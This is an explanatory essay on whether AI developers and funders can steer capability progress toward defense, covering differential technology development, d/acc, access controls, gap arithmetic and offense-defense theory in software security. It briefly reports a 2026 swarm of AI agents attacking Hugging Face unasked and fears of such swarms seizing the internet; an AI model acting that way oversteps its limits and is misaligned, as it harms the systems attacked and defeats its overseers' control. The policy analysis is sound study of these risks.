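# Can AI developers deliberately steer capability progress toward defense?

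## What would it mean to steer AI progress toward defense?

Differential technology development means influencing when technologies arrive, so that those that reduce a risk come before those that increase it. Its early proponents were thinking of engineered diseases and self-replicating machines. For AI, the question is whether the companies that build models, and the governments and funders around them, can speed up protective uses and delay harmful ones.

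Software security is one example. Nearly all large programs contain vulnerabilities, flaws that could let someone make the software do what its owner forbids, such as hand over a customer database. A laboratory that wants a model with better security skills can train it to find vulnerabilities, to write patches (changes to the software that remove them), or to write exploits (working methods of using them to attack a system). A patch protects only the systems on which somebody installs it, so attackers can still use the flaw against anyone who has not updated.

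Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) describes how a small team worked on the ability of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to find and patch vulnerabilities and to test simulated networks for weak points. The team "deliberately avoided" work that clearly favored attackers, such as advanced exploitation or writing malicious software. Leaving security out of the training would not have kept the model harmless, because Claude's earlier hacking skills were by-products of making it a better general assistant. General progress would have kept adding to those skills without anyone choosing the balance between offense and defense.

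Finding flaws is a difficult case because both attackers and defenders need to do it. Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) reported that a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, found more than 500 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in open-source libraries (freely shared components that many other programs include) with little or no prompting. The libraries' maintainers can use such a list to make repairs, but a criminal could use it to find where to break in. Technologies that serve both harmful and protective purposes in this way are called dual use.

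Patching seems to favor defense more than finding flaws does, but it is also harder. A patch has to remove the flaw without changing anything the program is supposed to do, and if nobody has written that down, the model must work it out from the code. Anthropic describes patching as a skill that emerges with general improvement, as flaw-finding did before it. If patching usually comes second, a laboratory that wants this seemingly most defensive skill sooner has to work on it deliberately.

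### From Bostrom to Sandbrink

People have long tried to steer technology toward defense. Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* starts with the Mohists, a school of thought in China's Warring States era. They tried to talk rulers out of attacking their neighbors. They also developed defensive warfare and taught it to cities under attack, hoping to make aggression impractical.

The modern term for this, "differential technological development", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2002 paper *Existential Risks*. Bostrom thought it was probably impossible to stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential, but saw more room to influence the order in which technologies arrive. He recommended "trying to retard the implementation of dangerous technologies and accelerate implementation of beneficial technologies", above all those that reduce the hazards of other technologies.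 In biotechnology, that meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors while delaying biological weapons. In nanotechnology, it meant deploying defenses before many independent powers had the means of attack.

Bostrom originally called a development that helps offense and defense equally "neutral", but made an exception for work by countries "we identify as responsible", whose technological lead would count as an advantage. The exception depends on who has the technology rather than what kind of technology it is, and an AI company reasons the same way when it says that it should have the strongest models because it is the careful one. Bostrom also listed superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, among the technologies worth hurrying, since it might shorten the dangerous gap between destructive nanomachines and the defenses against them. The scientist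 and writer Michael Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, suspects that few people would now say superintelligence reduces risk. Nielsen points out that the public worried about nanotechnology rather than superintelligence in 2002, and that the reverse is true today, so people's opinions of what counts as protective may simply depend on which danger they have in mind.

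Bostrom restated the idea in the 2014 book *Superintelligence* and again in 2019. In the 2019 version, which Nielsen quotes, Bostrom wrote of slowing the *development* of dangerous technologies rather than their *implementation*, as in the 2002 version. For AI, the two words can lead to different policies. A company that builds a powerful hacking model and then keeps it from most customers has held back its implementation but not its development.

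*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs, Swett, Dafoe and Sandberg, 2022) claims to be the first long academic treatment of the idea. It is written for research funders and regulators more than for philosophers. Its precedent is clean energy, which governments advanced ahead of competing technologies to limit climate change. The paper's first version defines the approach as "leveraging risk-reducing interactions between technologies by affecting their relative timing". A funder following this definition would consider how the technologies across a whole portfolio affect one another, whereas earlier work on responsible innovation mostly tried to shape one technology at a time.

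In a summary of the paper, Sandbrink and colleagues sort risk-reducing technologies into three kinds, for which Sandberg supplies most of the standard examples.

- **Safety technologies** modify the dangerous technology itself. Carbon capture does this for a coal plant. Permissive action links, which are locks that stop anyone without the code from arming a nuclear weapon, do it for warheads. They also show how a safety technology can fail after its invention: the military resented the locks, fitted them slowly, and may have set the codes to a row of zeros.
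- **Defensive technologies** leave the dangerous technology as it is and reduce the harm it can do. Sandberg offers seat belts and airbags, though one could as well call those modifications of the car. A cleaner case is encryption that can withstand quantum computers. It does nothing to a quantum computer, and its developers are racing to have it in place before machines exist that could break today's codes.
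- **Substitute technologies** deliver much the same benefit with less risk, as solar power does for fossil fuels and newer chemicals do for those that destroyed the ozone layer.

This typology works better for particular AI skills and products than for whole models. Alignment work, which aims to give a model goals its developers find acceptable, is a safety technology. A software patch is a defensive technology because it removes the flaw an attacker would exploit but leaves the attacker's tools intact. A single general model, however, can find the flaw, write the patch and draft the attack, so it does not fit in one category.

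Sandbrink and colleagues have made their claims more modest over time. In 2022 they proposed a "principle". The abstract they posted with a revision in December 2023 presents it as one lens for generating options, not a substitute for broader governance. The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), also changed the name. Every version depends on somebody being able to anticipate or identify what a technology will do, and somebody being able to alter its timing. Sandbrink and colleagues say both are "sometimes" possible.

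### d/acc and its two conditions

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, brought the idea to a much larger audience. In October 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published a manifesto for faster technological progress of every kind. Buterin (2023) replied a month later in *My techno-optimism*. He shared Andreessen's enthusiasm but argued that the direction of progress matters as well as the amount. In his view, some technologies make the world better far more reliably than others, and the pursuit of profit alone will not lead people to choose them.

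In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) calls the alternative decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration, or d/acc. It requires new technology to shift the offense-defense balance toward defense without relying on giving more power to central authorities. The offense-defense balance is how much an attacker must spend to succeed, compared with how much the defender must spend to stop the attack, in a given kind of conflict.

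Bostrom's definition has nothing like the second condition, and the exception for responsible countries conflicts with it. Buterin defends each condition by describing what happens without it. If people spread powerful technology widely and ignore defense, the world faces a constant risk of catastrophe, or of somebody setting themselves up as everyone's protector and never stepping down. If people pursue defense through central control, the central authority may itself be the danger. His examples are the Covid-19 pandemic, which may have started with government-funded research on making viruses more dangerous, and the World Health Organization's long failure to acknowledge that the disease is airborne. Buterin also thinks the two conditions support each other, because open and decentralized societies do best where defense is easy.

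With AI, meeting one condition can make it harder to meet the other. Suppose a company has a model that is very good at finding vulnerabilities. Giving it only to vetted defenders helps meet the first condition but works against the second, because one firm decides who counts as a defender. The company could instead release an open-weight model, one whose parameters (the numbers learned in training) anyone can download, run and modify. That spreads power, but it also equips attackers, and nobody can recall the copies. Buterin remains wary of the first option. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* reported that he published an essay in December 2026 opposing a plan for a supposedly safe company to seek a decisive lead, and arguing for open access to models, distributed defenses and international oversight.

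The 2023 essay also neglected half of Bostrom's formula. It said a good deal about speeding up defenses but, as Buterin later conceded, little about slowing anything down beyond vague appeals not to build risky forms of superintelligence. People in AI safety objected that this might be enough if strong AI were fifty years away, but not if it were three. Buterin found this the most compelling criticism and answered it in 2025 with two proposals, which he describes as temporary stopgaps. The first was legal liability for harm that AI causes. The second was an emergency brake on industrial AI hardware that would stop the chips unless three international bodies signed off every week. The brake could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. It would stop a hospital's security team along with the people attacking it, so its value lies in giving defenses time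 to catch up.

### Three levers and who holds them

People discussing "defensive AI" tend to conflate three decisions: what developers train a model to do, who may use it and when, and what people build with it. Different people make these decisions, often months apart, and one decision can undo the defensive benefit of another.

Developers have almost sole control over training. They choose the data, the practice tasks and the skills to reward, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5. Governments and funders can press or pay them, but rarely take part in these choices. The weakness of steering through training is spillover, a gain in offensive capability caused by work meant to improve defense (or the reverse). Training a model to recognize dangerous flaws may also teach it much of what it needs to exploit them.

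The developer also has first control over access, provided that the model runs on its own servers. It can then practice differential access, giving defenders a capability earlier or with fewer restrictions than other users. Before releasing Sonnet 4.5, for example, Anthropic worked with organizations that tried the model on real tasks such as fixing vulnerabilities and testing network security. The developer can also put a safeguard classifier in front of the model to detect risky requests and block or reroute them, and it can monitor for abuse. In 2025, Anthropic caught and disrupted a criminal who was using Claude to run a large data-extortion scheme that would once have taken a whole team. All of these controls depend on the company keeping the model's parameters to itself, because anyone can run a copy of an open-weight model without the classifier or the company's monitoring. Governments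 can also influence access by regulating who may buy advanced chips or use the strongest models.

Far more people can use the applications lever, because anyone with access to a capable model can build a defensive product on it, whatever its developers intended when they trained it. In the summer of 2025, teams in a contest run by DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, used language models, including Claude, to build systems that searched millions of lines of code for vulnerabilities to patch. The systems found flaws that the organizers had planted and some real ones that nobody had known about. AI developers build applications too. Anthropic's *Defend at the pace threats now demand* advertises tools that search a customer's code for vulnerabilities, check each finding a second time and trace it to its root cause. The stated reason for the tools is that "findings now arrive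 faster than teams can fix them."

Funders' clearest role here is to pay, through prizes or grants, for defensive tools that no company would find profitable. Buterin expects this problem to be common, because it is hard to charge for a defense that nobody controls. Funders can also support protections that contain no AI. Buterin's list of fields includes biological and physical defense, computer security, and resistance to manipulation, and some of the favored examples are as simple as cleaner indoor air.

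The levers can work against one another, so a model's training alone doesn't determine whether it helps defense. A laboratory might carefully train a model to avoid offensive skills and then release it to everyone, including people who will build attack tools around its ability to find flaws. Another laboratory might build a model that is very good at hacking, give it only to the maintainers of important software, and do more for defense than the first.

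None of the three levers makes the hospitals, utilities and businesses that run the software install patches, and they may have little reason to hurry. Governments could change that through liability law. One of Buterin's suggestions is to make the owners or operators of any equipment liable if an AI takes it over, for instance by hacking, in the course of doing catastrophic harm. The risk of having to pay for the damage would give operators a reason to secure their machines beforehand.

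## Why might changing the order of technologies reduce risk?

The argument for putting defenses first has four premises:

1. Technologies differ in their net effect on risk.
2. People can change the order in which technologies arrive.
3. Somebody can tell in advance which technologies will reduce risk.
4. Attackers will not adapt enough to cancel the gain.

Whether anyone can recognize a protective technology before it exists is a large question of its own. Suppose for now that somebody can.

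Few people deny that some technologies reduce risk more than others. Nielsen, who has many doubts about the idea of changing their order, grants that flame-retardant building materials and safer aircraft design clearly reduce risk. Order can matter even among technologies that everyone eventually wants. Sandberg sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages, and thinks the opposite order would have prevented the great epidemics in the Americas. But a defense only helps once it protects the people at risk, which can be long after its invention. People in China were inoculating against smallpox by 1549 and perhaps centuries earlier, so a defense may have existed before Columbus sailed, but nobody in the Americas had it.

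### How much is a shorter gap worth?

In a passage that Nielsen quotes, Bostrom wrote of a "period of vulnerability" between the development of dangerous nanomachines and the deployment of defenses against them. Some simple arithmetic gives a sense of what it is worth to shorten such a period. Suppose that disaster strikes at a constant rate of 10% a year while an attack exists without its defense, and that the risk is zero at all other times. The chance of a disaster during a gap of G years is then

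$$P = 1 - e^{-0.1G}$$

A 24-month gap carries a chance of about 18%. If a funder pays for work that makes the defense ready 12 months sooner, the gap shrinks to 12 months and the chance falls to about 9.5%.

Suppose attackers also learn from this work, which brings the attack forward by 6 months. The gap is then 18 months and the chance about 14%, so this spillover removes roughly half the benefit. In general, work that brings the defense forward by d months and the attack forward by s months shortens the gap by d − s, so the gap stays the same if s = d. With 12 months of spillover, the chance is back at 18%, and the dangerous period starts a year earlier than if the funder had done nothing.

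An imperfect defense lowers the break-even point. If the defense stops a share e of attacks, each month of having it sooner removes only that share of the month's risk, whereas each month of having the attack sooner adds a full month's risk. The gain therefore disappears when s, the months of spillover, equals e × d, where d is the months of earlier defense. If only half of the vulnerable systems are patched, e is about one half, so the 6 months of spillover in the funder example would cancel the benefit of getting the defense 12 months earlier.

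The constant rate is unrealistic too. Bostrom worried most about many independent powers having the means of attack, which suggests that the risk grows as more of them get it. If the yearly rate climbs steadily from zero to 20% over two years, the 24-month gap still carries an 18% chance, but ending it after 12 months cuts the chance to 5%. Other attacks do most of their damage at the start, when nobody is ready. If the rate instead falls steadily from 20% to zero over the two years, ending the gap after 12 months only cuts the chance to 14%. A defense that comes a little late therefore helps much more against a threat that spreads slowly.

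### Can people change the order?

Delaying a dangerous invention could reduce risk even if someone will eventually build it, because the length of the gap between a dangerous technology and the defense against it depends on when each arrives. A technological determinist would say that no one can control this. Bostrom's technology completion conjecture is a careful version of that view: unless research effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important capability that some possible technology could provide. But the conjecture is only about whether a technology will arrive, so it doesn't rule out changing when it does.

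Some technologies have to come before others, as clear glass had to come before the telescope. But Sandberg argues that many technologies develop slowly and independently, so their order is largely a matter of chance. Some are "sleeping beauties" that people could have built long before they did, such as semaphore systems for sending messages over long distances. Others, such as leading AI models, are developed by several groups almost at once because the necessary parts exist and many people want the result. A specialized defensive tool with no obvious buyer could easily be a sleeping beauty.

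People have sped up technologies before. Sandberg estimates that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program each reached its goal at least a decade sooner than it would have been reached otherwise, but he calls them bad examples because a superpower in an arms race spent a noticeable part of its budget on each. Solar power is a better example. The price of a solar panel has fallen by about 20% with every doubling of the total number shipped, so ten doublings cut it by almost 90%. Governments and companies that bought panels before they were competitive helped bring the price down.

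Attempts to slow technologies down have had mixed results. The US government tried to limit the spread of strong encryption in the 1990s and largely failed, because code is easy to send across borders. Efforts to limit nuclear weapons have worked better, even though the basic science leaked, because a bomb requires rare materials and conspicuous factories. Bans on human cloning seem to have held mainly because few people want to clone humans. From cases like these, Sandberg concludes that a ban has the best chance when the technology needs large and visible infrastructure, when few people want it, and when one authority can decide on the ban and enforce it.

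AI only partly fits this pattern. Training a leading model takes enormous data centers, which are about as hard to hide as a uranium plant, but the finished model is a file that is as easy to copy as encryption code. Demand for AI is also immense. The supply chain has some points of control, and Nielsen describes one. The Dutch company ASML has a near-monopoly on the machines that print the most advanced chips, and in 2018 the United States pressed it to restrict sales to China. Nielsen guesses that a competitor might need well over a decade to replicate the machines.

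Sandberg found no ban that was completely effective. Nielsen answers this kind of objection by comparing bans to house locks, which are worth having even though they won't stop a determined burglar. If a defense is on its way, even a ban that fails after two years helps, because it can shorten the time people are exposed to the technology without a defense by up to two years. An imperfect ban is poor protection against Bostrom's self-replicating machines, because a single breach could be fatal.

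### What if attackers adapt?

Attackers keep innovating while defenders catch up. When governments ban a recreational drug, chemists design a slightly different one that the law does not cover. Sandberg also mentions criminals' innovations in making fentanyl. In 1995 governments agreed to ban laser weapons intended to blind people, but weapons developers have since produced lasers that dazzle people or blind sensors. The Mohists' fortifications protected cities until besiegers found better ways to take them.

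When attackers adapt, e, the share of attacks that the defense stops, falls. A defense that stops 80% of attacks is worthwhile with up to almost 10 months of spillover for every 12 months it gains. If attackers learn to get around it and the share drops to 40%, the limit falls to less than 5 months. A project that was worthwhile at the start can therefore become harmful even if the defense itself doesn't change.

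Some defenses leave attackers fewer weaknesses to exploit. Sandberg borrows a rule from research on technological fixes: the fix should act directly on the cause of the problem. Patching a flaw forces the attacker to find another. A filter that recognizes known malicious programs is easier to evade, since a small change to the program may be enough. Cleaner indoor air works against airborne germs in general, including any designed in the future.

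### Must the threat come first?

Another objection is that defenders often cannot prepare for a threat until somebody has invented it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes a version of this argument about AI in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He writes that slowing AI down made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. The models of that period could hardly deceive anyone or carry out a cyberattack, so studying them to learn how to control dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

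Quantum-resistant encryption is the best counterexample. Mathematicians worked out what a large quantum computer would do to today's codes well before anybody could build one, and that was enough to start on replacements. But they had an exact theory of the threat, and no such theory predicts how a future AI model will misbehave.

If a defense always arrives 24 months after the threat appears, delaying the threat by a year also delays the defense by a year, and the gap is still 24 months. Slowing down helps only when defenders already have something to study and attackers cannot yet do much harm with it. Amodei thinks AI has now reached that point, and calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. Amodei also thinks that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce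 the risk. Differential access rests on similar reasoning.

### Does defensive work hasten AI in general?

A company that wants to build the best defensive AI needs a very capable model, and its success gives rivals a reason to build one too. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, concedes that this applies to Anthropic. He argues that a leading company can do more to pull others toward careful practices, but that "being ahead also accelerates the field." The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this is a bad tradeoff. He considers even Anthropic's safety standards woefully inadequate, and notes that by Amodei's own account a company can still set an example from second place.

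Faster progress can either shrink or widen the gap between an attack and the defense against it. Suppose the attack is due in month 24 and the defense in month 48. If all research runs twice as fast, they arrive in months 12 and 24, and the gap shrinks from 24 months to 12. But suppose the defense requires hospitals to replace insecure equipment, which takes them 48 months however fast the research goes. Then the attack moves up to month 12, the gap grows to 36 months, and the chance of disaster rises from 18% to 26%. Speeding up all research is therefore most dangerous where people have to install, build or approve the defense. For example, a hospital may have to wait for a night when it can switch a system off before it installs a patch, even if AI can write the patch in minutes.

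### What if there are only three years?

The same arithmetic explains why Buterin found the short-timelines objection so compelling. If a defense needs ten years of work and the attack is three years away, the gap is seven years. At a risk of 10% a year, the chance of disaster during that gap is about 50%. Doubling the pace of the defensive work still leaves a two-year gap and an 18% chance of disaster.

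Amodei worries about an even shorter timescale. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, though no one had asked them to. That September, Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers.

Buterin's first answer is legal liability, because he distrusts rules tied to current technology. The main AI bill of 2024, California's SB-1047, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Soon afterwards, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a leading model for about $6 million, and other developers began to shift spending from training models to running them. Liability would not depend on such a threshold. Buterin would place it first on users, because they decide what an AI does. Since many users could never pay for the damage from a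 catastrophe, the companies that build models or offer them as a service would have to share the liability.

Buterin admits that liability would not cover armed forces, which he considers the most likely to cause an AI catastrophe. Amodei also wants to keep liability but, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, disagrees that it is sufficient. AI companies should pay for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they obeyed AI regulations. Mowshowitz agrees that liability is not enough on its own, because the incentives are misaligned.

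The emergency brake on AI chips is the stronger measure, and much of its design is meant to prevent exemptions. Chips would need weekly signatures from three international bodies to keep running, and at least one of those bodies would have no military ties. The signatures would not be tied to particular machines, so the bodies could not keep one data center running without keeping them all running. The brake would not apply to consumer computers, and it would burden developers little until somebody used it. Buterin thinks one year of working as if at war could be worth a hundred years of complacency.

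In the ten-year example, a two-year brake moves the attack from year three to year five. Defensive work at double pace also finishes in year five, which closes the gap. But if that work relies on AI, the brake slows it too. If it falls back to its ordinary pace for those two years, it finishes in year six, leaving a one-year gap with a 9.5% chance of disaster. The brake also works only for a limited time. Buterin thinks a laptop will probably be able to do in five years whatever a supercomputer can do today.

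### Slowing down at Anthropic

In late 2026 Anthropic tried a much milder slowdown on its own. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that the company had postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's parameters from theft and to improve its alignment. Amodei, the company's CEO, said no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

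Amodei also proposed legally requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly stronger model to improve future ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day waiting period on its own.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put these measures into its model of how AI speeds up AI research. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the group's median estimates. The two estimates here of the effect on superintelligence come from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), which used the same model.

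| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day waiting period | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60–90-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60-day waiting period | Superintelligence | 126 days |

A six-week pretraining delay amounts to only two or three days because the company's staff can still run experiments and improve existing models, so the big training run starts with better methods. The waiting periods have a larger effect because they keep the newest model from being used in that research, though Gould and Bostock note that the best model already in use is only slightly behind. Lifland suspects that the estimate for the pretraining delay is a little too low. Even so, cutting three days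 from a 24-month gap lowers the chance of disaster by less than a tenth of a percentage point, while cutting 126 days would lower it from 18% to about 15%.

Amodei called the six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay may well be substantial for Anthropic, but it could still have only a tiny effect on when dangerous AI arrives. A commenter on StanislavKrym's (2026) post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* wondered whether the company had reached a point in its normal cycle where it needed its computers for something else. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was harsher about the 14-day wait. He had compared Amodei's September plan to driving toward the Grand Canyon in fog at 50 kilometers an hour instead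 of 90, and he now revised the 50 to 85.

These estimates cover only when new capabilities arrive, but the gap also depends on when safety methods are ready. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from capabilities teams to projects that include alignment. If they get good safety methods ready even a month sooner, they will shorten the gap more than the delay does. Better protection against theft could matter even more, because a thief who copies the model's parameters gets the new capabilities at once.

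One actor can also speed up a defense much more easily than it can slow down a threat. Sandberg explains this with the "unilateralist's curse". If ten laboratories could each release something dangerous, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe, the chance that at least one releases it is 40%. The same logic helps protective work. If ten funders each have a 20% chance of seeing the value of a defensive project, the chance that at least one will pay for it is 89%.

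A company that slows down alone can delay a capability only until a competitor has it. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of the leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The statement says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools, which did not yet exist, for slowing everyone down together.

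How much slowing is necessary depends on how long the gap is, and Amodei and Lifland disagree widely about this. Amodei regards a halt to AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. By Amodei's estimate, American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so the United States could not slow down for that long by itself without losing its lead. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an agreement with China.

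## Can a technology be recognized as defensive before it exists?

A funder who wants defenses to arrive first has to identify them early, sometimes years before anyone has used them. Diplomats faced a similar problem at the disarmament conference that opened in Geneva in 1932. In a message to the delegates the next year, Franklin Roosevelt proposed that every country give up the weapons that make a successful attack possible, so that everyone's defenses would become impregnable. The delegates spent much of their time trying to agree on which weapons those were. Salvador de Madariaga of Spain thought the effort was hopeless, because whether a weapon looks offensive or defensive depends on which end of it you are facing. Britain's foreign secretary, John Simon, answered that many weapons clearly belong in one category even if the line between the two is blurry.

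A committee of military experts suggested using mobility to tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. A fortress or a fixed gun can keep an army out but cannot occupy foreign land. Heavy tanks and mobile heavy artillery can help an army occupy it, and most delegations agreed that these weapons were especially valuable to a country planning an attack.

But even immobile defenses can help an aggressor. In 1936 Germany's foreign minister predicted that the countries of Central Europe would rethink their foreign policies once Germany had fortified its western border, because they would see that France could no longer invade Germany. Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without the air defenses that covered its troops, even though anti-aircraft missiles seem defensive because they do nothing until an enemy aircraft comes within range.

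A security dilemma arises when one country's efforts to protect itself leave its neighbors less safe. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, trace the theory to a 1978 article by Robert Jervis, who argued that the dilemma gets worse as attack gets easier. The ease of attack depends on what spending on attack achieves against spending on defense, and on how much a country gains by moving first. Whether anyone can tell the tools of attack from the tools of defense is a separate question. When the two are distinguishable, a country can protect itself without frightening its neighbors, and the neighbors get some warning if it starts buying tools of attack.

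An AI model does badly on the Geneva experts' test because it is a file that can run on any suitable chips. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (Corsi, Kilian and Mallah, 2024) sides with Madariaga and argues that, with some exceptions, advanced AI is neither offensive nor defensive in itself. The pattern recognition that spots an intruder on a network can also help an intruder avoid notice. The paper lists six factors that push a system toward offense or defense: what it can do, who can use it, how easily people can modify it, how it spreads, what safeguards it has, and the society around it.

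A developer can estimate what a model can do by testing it in a laboratory, but whether the model favors defense also depends heavily on decisions made after training. Corsi and colleagues also suspect that attackers often have a natural advantage, because exploiting one weakness takes less coordination than protecting everything.

### A ratio of costs

Much of the theory concerns the cost of defeating a weapon rather than the weapon's purpose. Glaser and Kaufmann (1998), in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, divide the cost of the forces an attacker needs for an invasion by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. In Sean Lynn-Jones's version, which Garfinkel and Dafoe quote, a state that must spend $3 million to overcome the $1 million its neighbor has spent on defense faces a balance of 3:1. A higher ratio favors the defender.

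By this measure, the same machine can score differently in different settings. Mountains and oceans make invasion harder. So did Russia's railways, whose tracks were wider than its neighbors', though they also hindered Russian armies going west. Skill matters too. German tanks led the attack through the Ardennes that defeated France in 1940, but the French also had tanks, and a well-placed reserve could have cut the attackers off.

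The attacker's aim is just as important. A gang that wants a ransom from any hospital can pick the one with the weakest security, but if it wants a particular patient's records, it has to break into the hospital that holds them. That may be much harder, even if every hospital runs the same software.

Some critics concluded that nobody could measure the offense-defense balance, but Glaser and Kaufmann think they exaggerated the difficulty. The argument continued in *Taking Offense at Offense Defense Theory* (Glaser, Goddard and colleagues, 1998), an exchange of letters between three critics and three defenders of the theory. Blagden (2021), in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?*, was still asking whether technology, geography and human factors combine into a balance that substantially affects war.

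A funder can choose between two security projects despite much of this uncertainty. The funder needs to name an attacker, a target and an aim, and then judge which way each project would move the ratio in that case, without having to estimate a single ratio for the whole world.

### What happens when both sides improve

AI is likely to make attackers and defenders more capable at the same time. Garfinkel and Dafoe show why this often changes the balance between them, even if both sides' investments grow in proportion. If the ratio needed to win were fixed, and one side's $3 million just defeated the other's $1 million, then $6 million would just defeat $2 million.

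Suppose an army can cross a border at ten places, each with room for one division, and defenders can destroy twice their own number before the attackers overrun them. If each side has one division, the defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it places a tenth of its division at each crossing. The attacker sends its whole division to one crossing, loses 0.2 of it, and gets 0.8 through. With two divisions on each side, 1.2 get through. With four on each side, only 0.8 get through, and with five, none do, because the half division at each crossing can destroy the full division that attacks it.

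The two armies were equal throughout, and their weapons and skill did not change. Adding troops to both sides first helped the attacker exploit gaps in the line, and then helped the defender close them. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling. In their example, France did not extend the fortifications of its Maginot Line along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany exploited the gap. Garfinkel and Dafoe think France might have defended itself notably better if both countries had been able to spend twice as much.

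Software flaws can behave like crossings. Suppose that a program has ten flaws and that programmers add no new ones. Each side finds any given flaw with the same probability p, independently of what the other side finds. The attacker wants a zero-day, a vulnerability that the defender does not know about. A given flaw becomes one with probability p(1 − p), because the attacker has to find it and the defender has to miss it. The chance that the attacker holds at least one zero-day is then

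$$P = 1 - (1 - p(1-p))^{10}$$

This is about 61% when p is 0.1, 94% when p is 0.5, 61% again when p is 0.9, and just under 10% when p is 0.99. The average number of zero-days rises from 0.9 to 2.5, then falls back to 0.9 and finally to 0.1. Tools that raise the share of flaws each side finds from a tenth to nine-tenths would therefore leave the defender no safer, after a more dangerous period.

When attackers and defenders each find only a few of a system's flaws, defenders mostly repair flaws that no attacker had found. The security researcher Eric Rescorla used this point to argue that looking for flaws does little to disarm attackers. Garfinkel and Dafoe accept that he may be right in this case. But when both sides find most of the flaws, the defender is much more likely to have already found any given flaw that an attacker finds.

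The defender gains much more if only its own tools improve. If both sides start at p = 0.5, raising only the defender's probability to 0.9 cuts the chance of a zero-day from 94% to 40%. Raising only the attacker's to 0.9 increases that chance to more than 99%.

Defenders have more trouble eliminating the last zero-days in large programs. If a program has 1,000 flaws instead of ten, an attacker can still expect about ten zero-days when the defender finds 99% of the flaws. A single good vulnerability can be enough for an attack, and to bring the chance of even one zero-day below 10%, both sides would have to find all but about one flaw in 10,000.

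The calculation also depends on several assumptions that may fail:

- **Independent discoveries.** Automated tools may find the same flaws more often than people working in their own ways would, which helps defenders. If p is 0.5 but the defender finds 80% of whatever the attacker finds, the chance of a zero-day is 65% rather than 94%.
- **No new flaws.** Programmers keep changing their software. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect a decisive advantage for defense only if defenders can find most of the flaws in their systems and do so faster than new ones appear.
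- **Instant repair.** The formula treats a flaw as harmless as soon as the defender finds it, even if a hospital has yet to install the patch.

Slow patching can eliminate the defensive phase. If the hospital has installed any available patch with probability q, the attacker can use a given flaw against it with probability p(1 − qp). The chance that at least one of ten flaws works is as follows.

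| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Hospital installs every patch | Installs 90% | Installs 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 61% | 61% | 63% |
| 50% | 94% | 96% | 99% |
| 90% | 61% | 85% | Over 99% |
| 99% | 10% | 68% | Over 99% |

If the hospital installs half the patches or fewer, better flaw-finding on both sides helps only the attacker. The hospital's real position is probably worse than the table shows, because an attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program to learn what the patch fixed.

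Some kinds of defense may never reach the point where extra spending by both sides helps the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe discuss a simple model of missile defense in which each interceptor has a fixed chance of hitting its target. If that chance is 80%, ten interceptors facing ten missiles let through an average of two, and 100 facing 100 let through an average of 20. A ship cannot easily surround itself with a solid wall of interceptors, because they would get in each other's way. Garfinkel and Dafoe think defensive drones have a better chance of filling the space around a target, because they can hover and take on several attackers in turn, but they consider this far from certain.

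Their general account gives four conditions that together are enough to produce the pattern. The attacker must be able to exploit gaps while spending is low. The defender must be able to cover every point of attack eventually, and must win wherever its coverage is complete. The attack must fail overall if it fails at every point. People can check these conditions before a technology exists, but estimating how much spending it takes to get past the dangerous stage is much harder.

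### More than one balance

The blog The Course Correct argues that there is no single offense-defense balance, using two imaginary countries as an example. Countryland wants half of mountainous Nationplace, and attacking takes three times the resources that resisting does, a balance of 3:1. If Countryland wants the whole country, the balance might be only 1:1, because Nationplace has too few people to defend all of its territory. Nationplace could therefore make the smaller invasion a little harder and end up tempting Countryland into the larger one.

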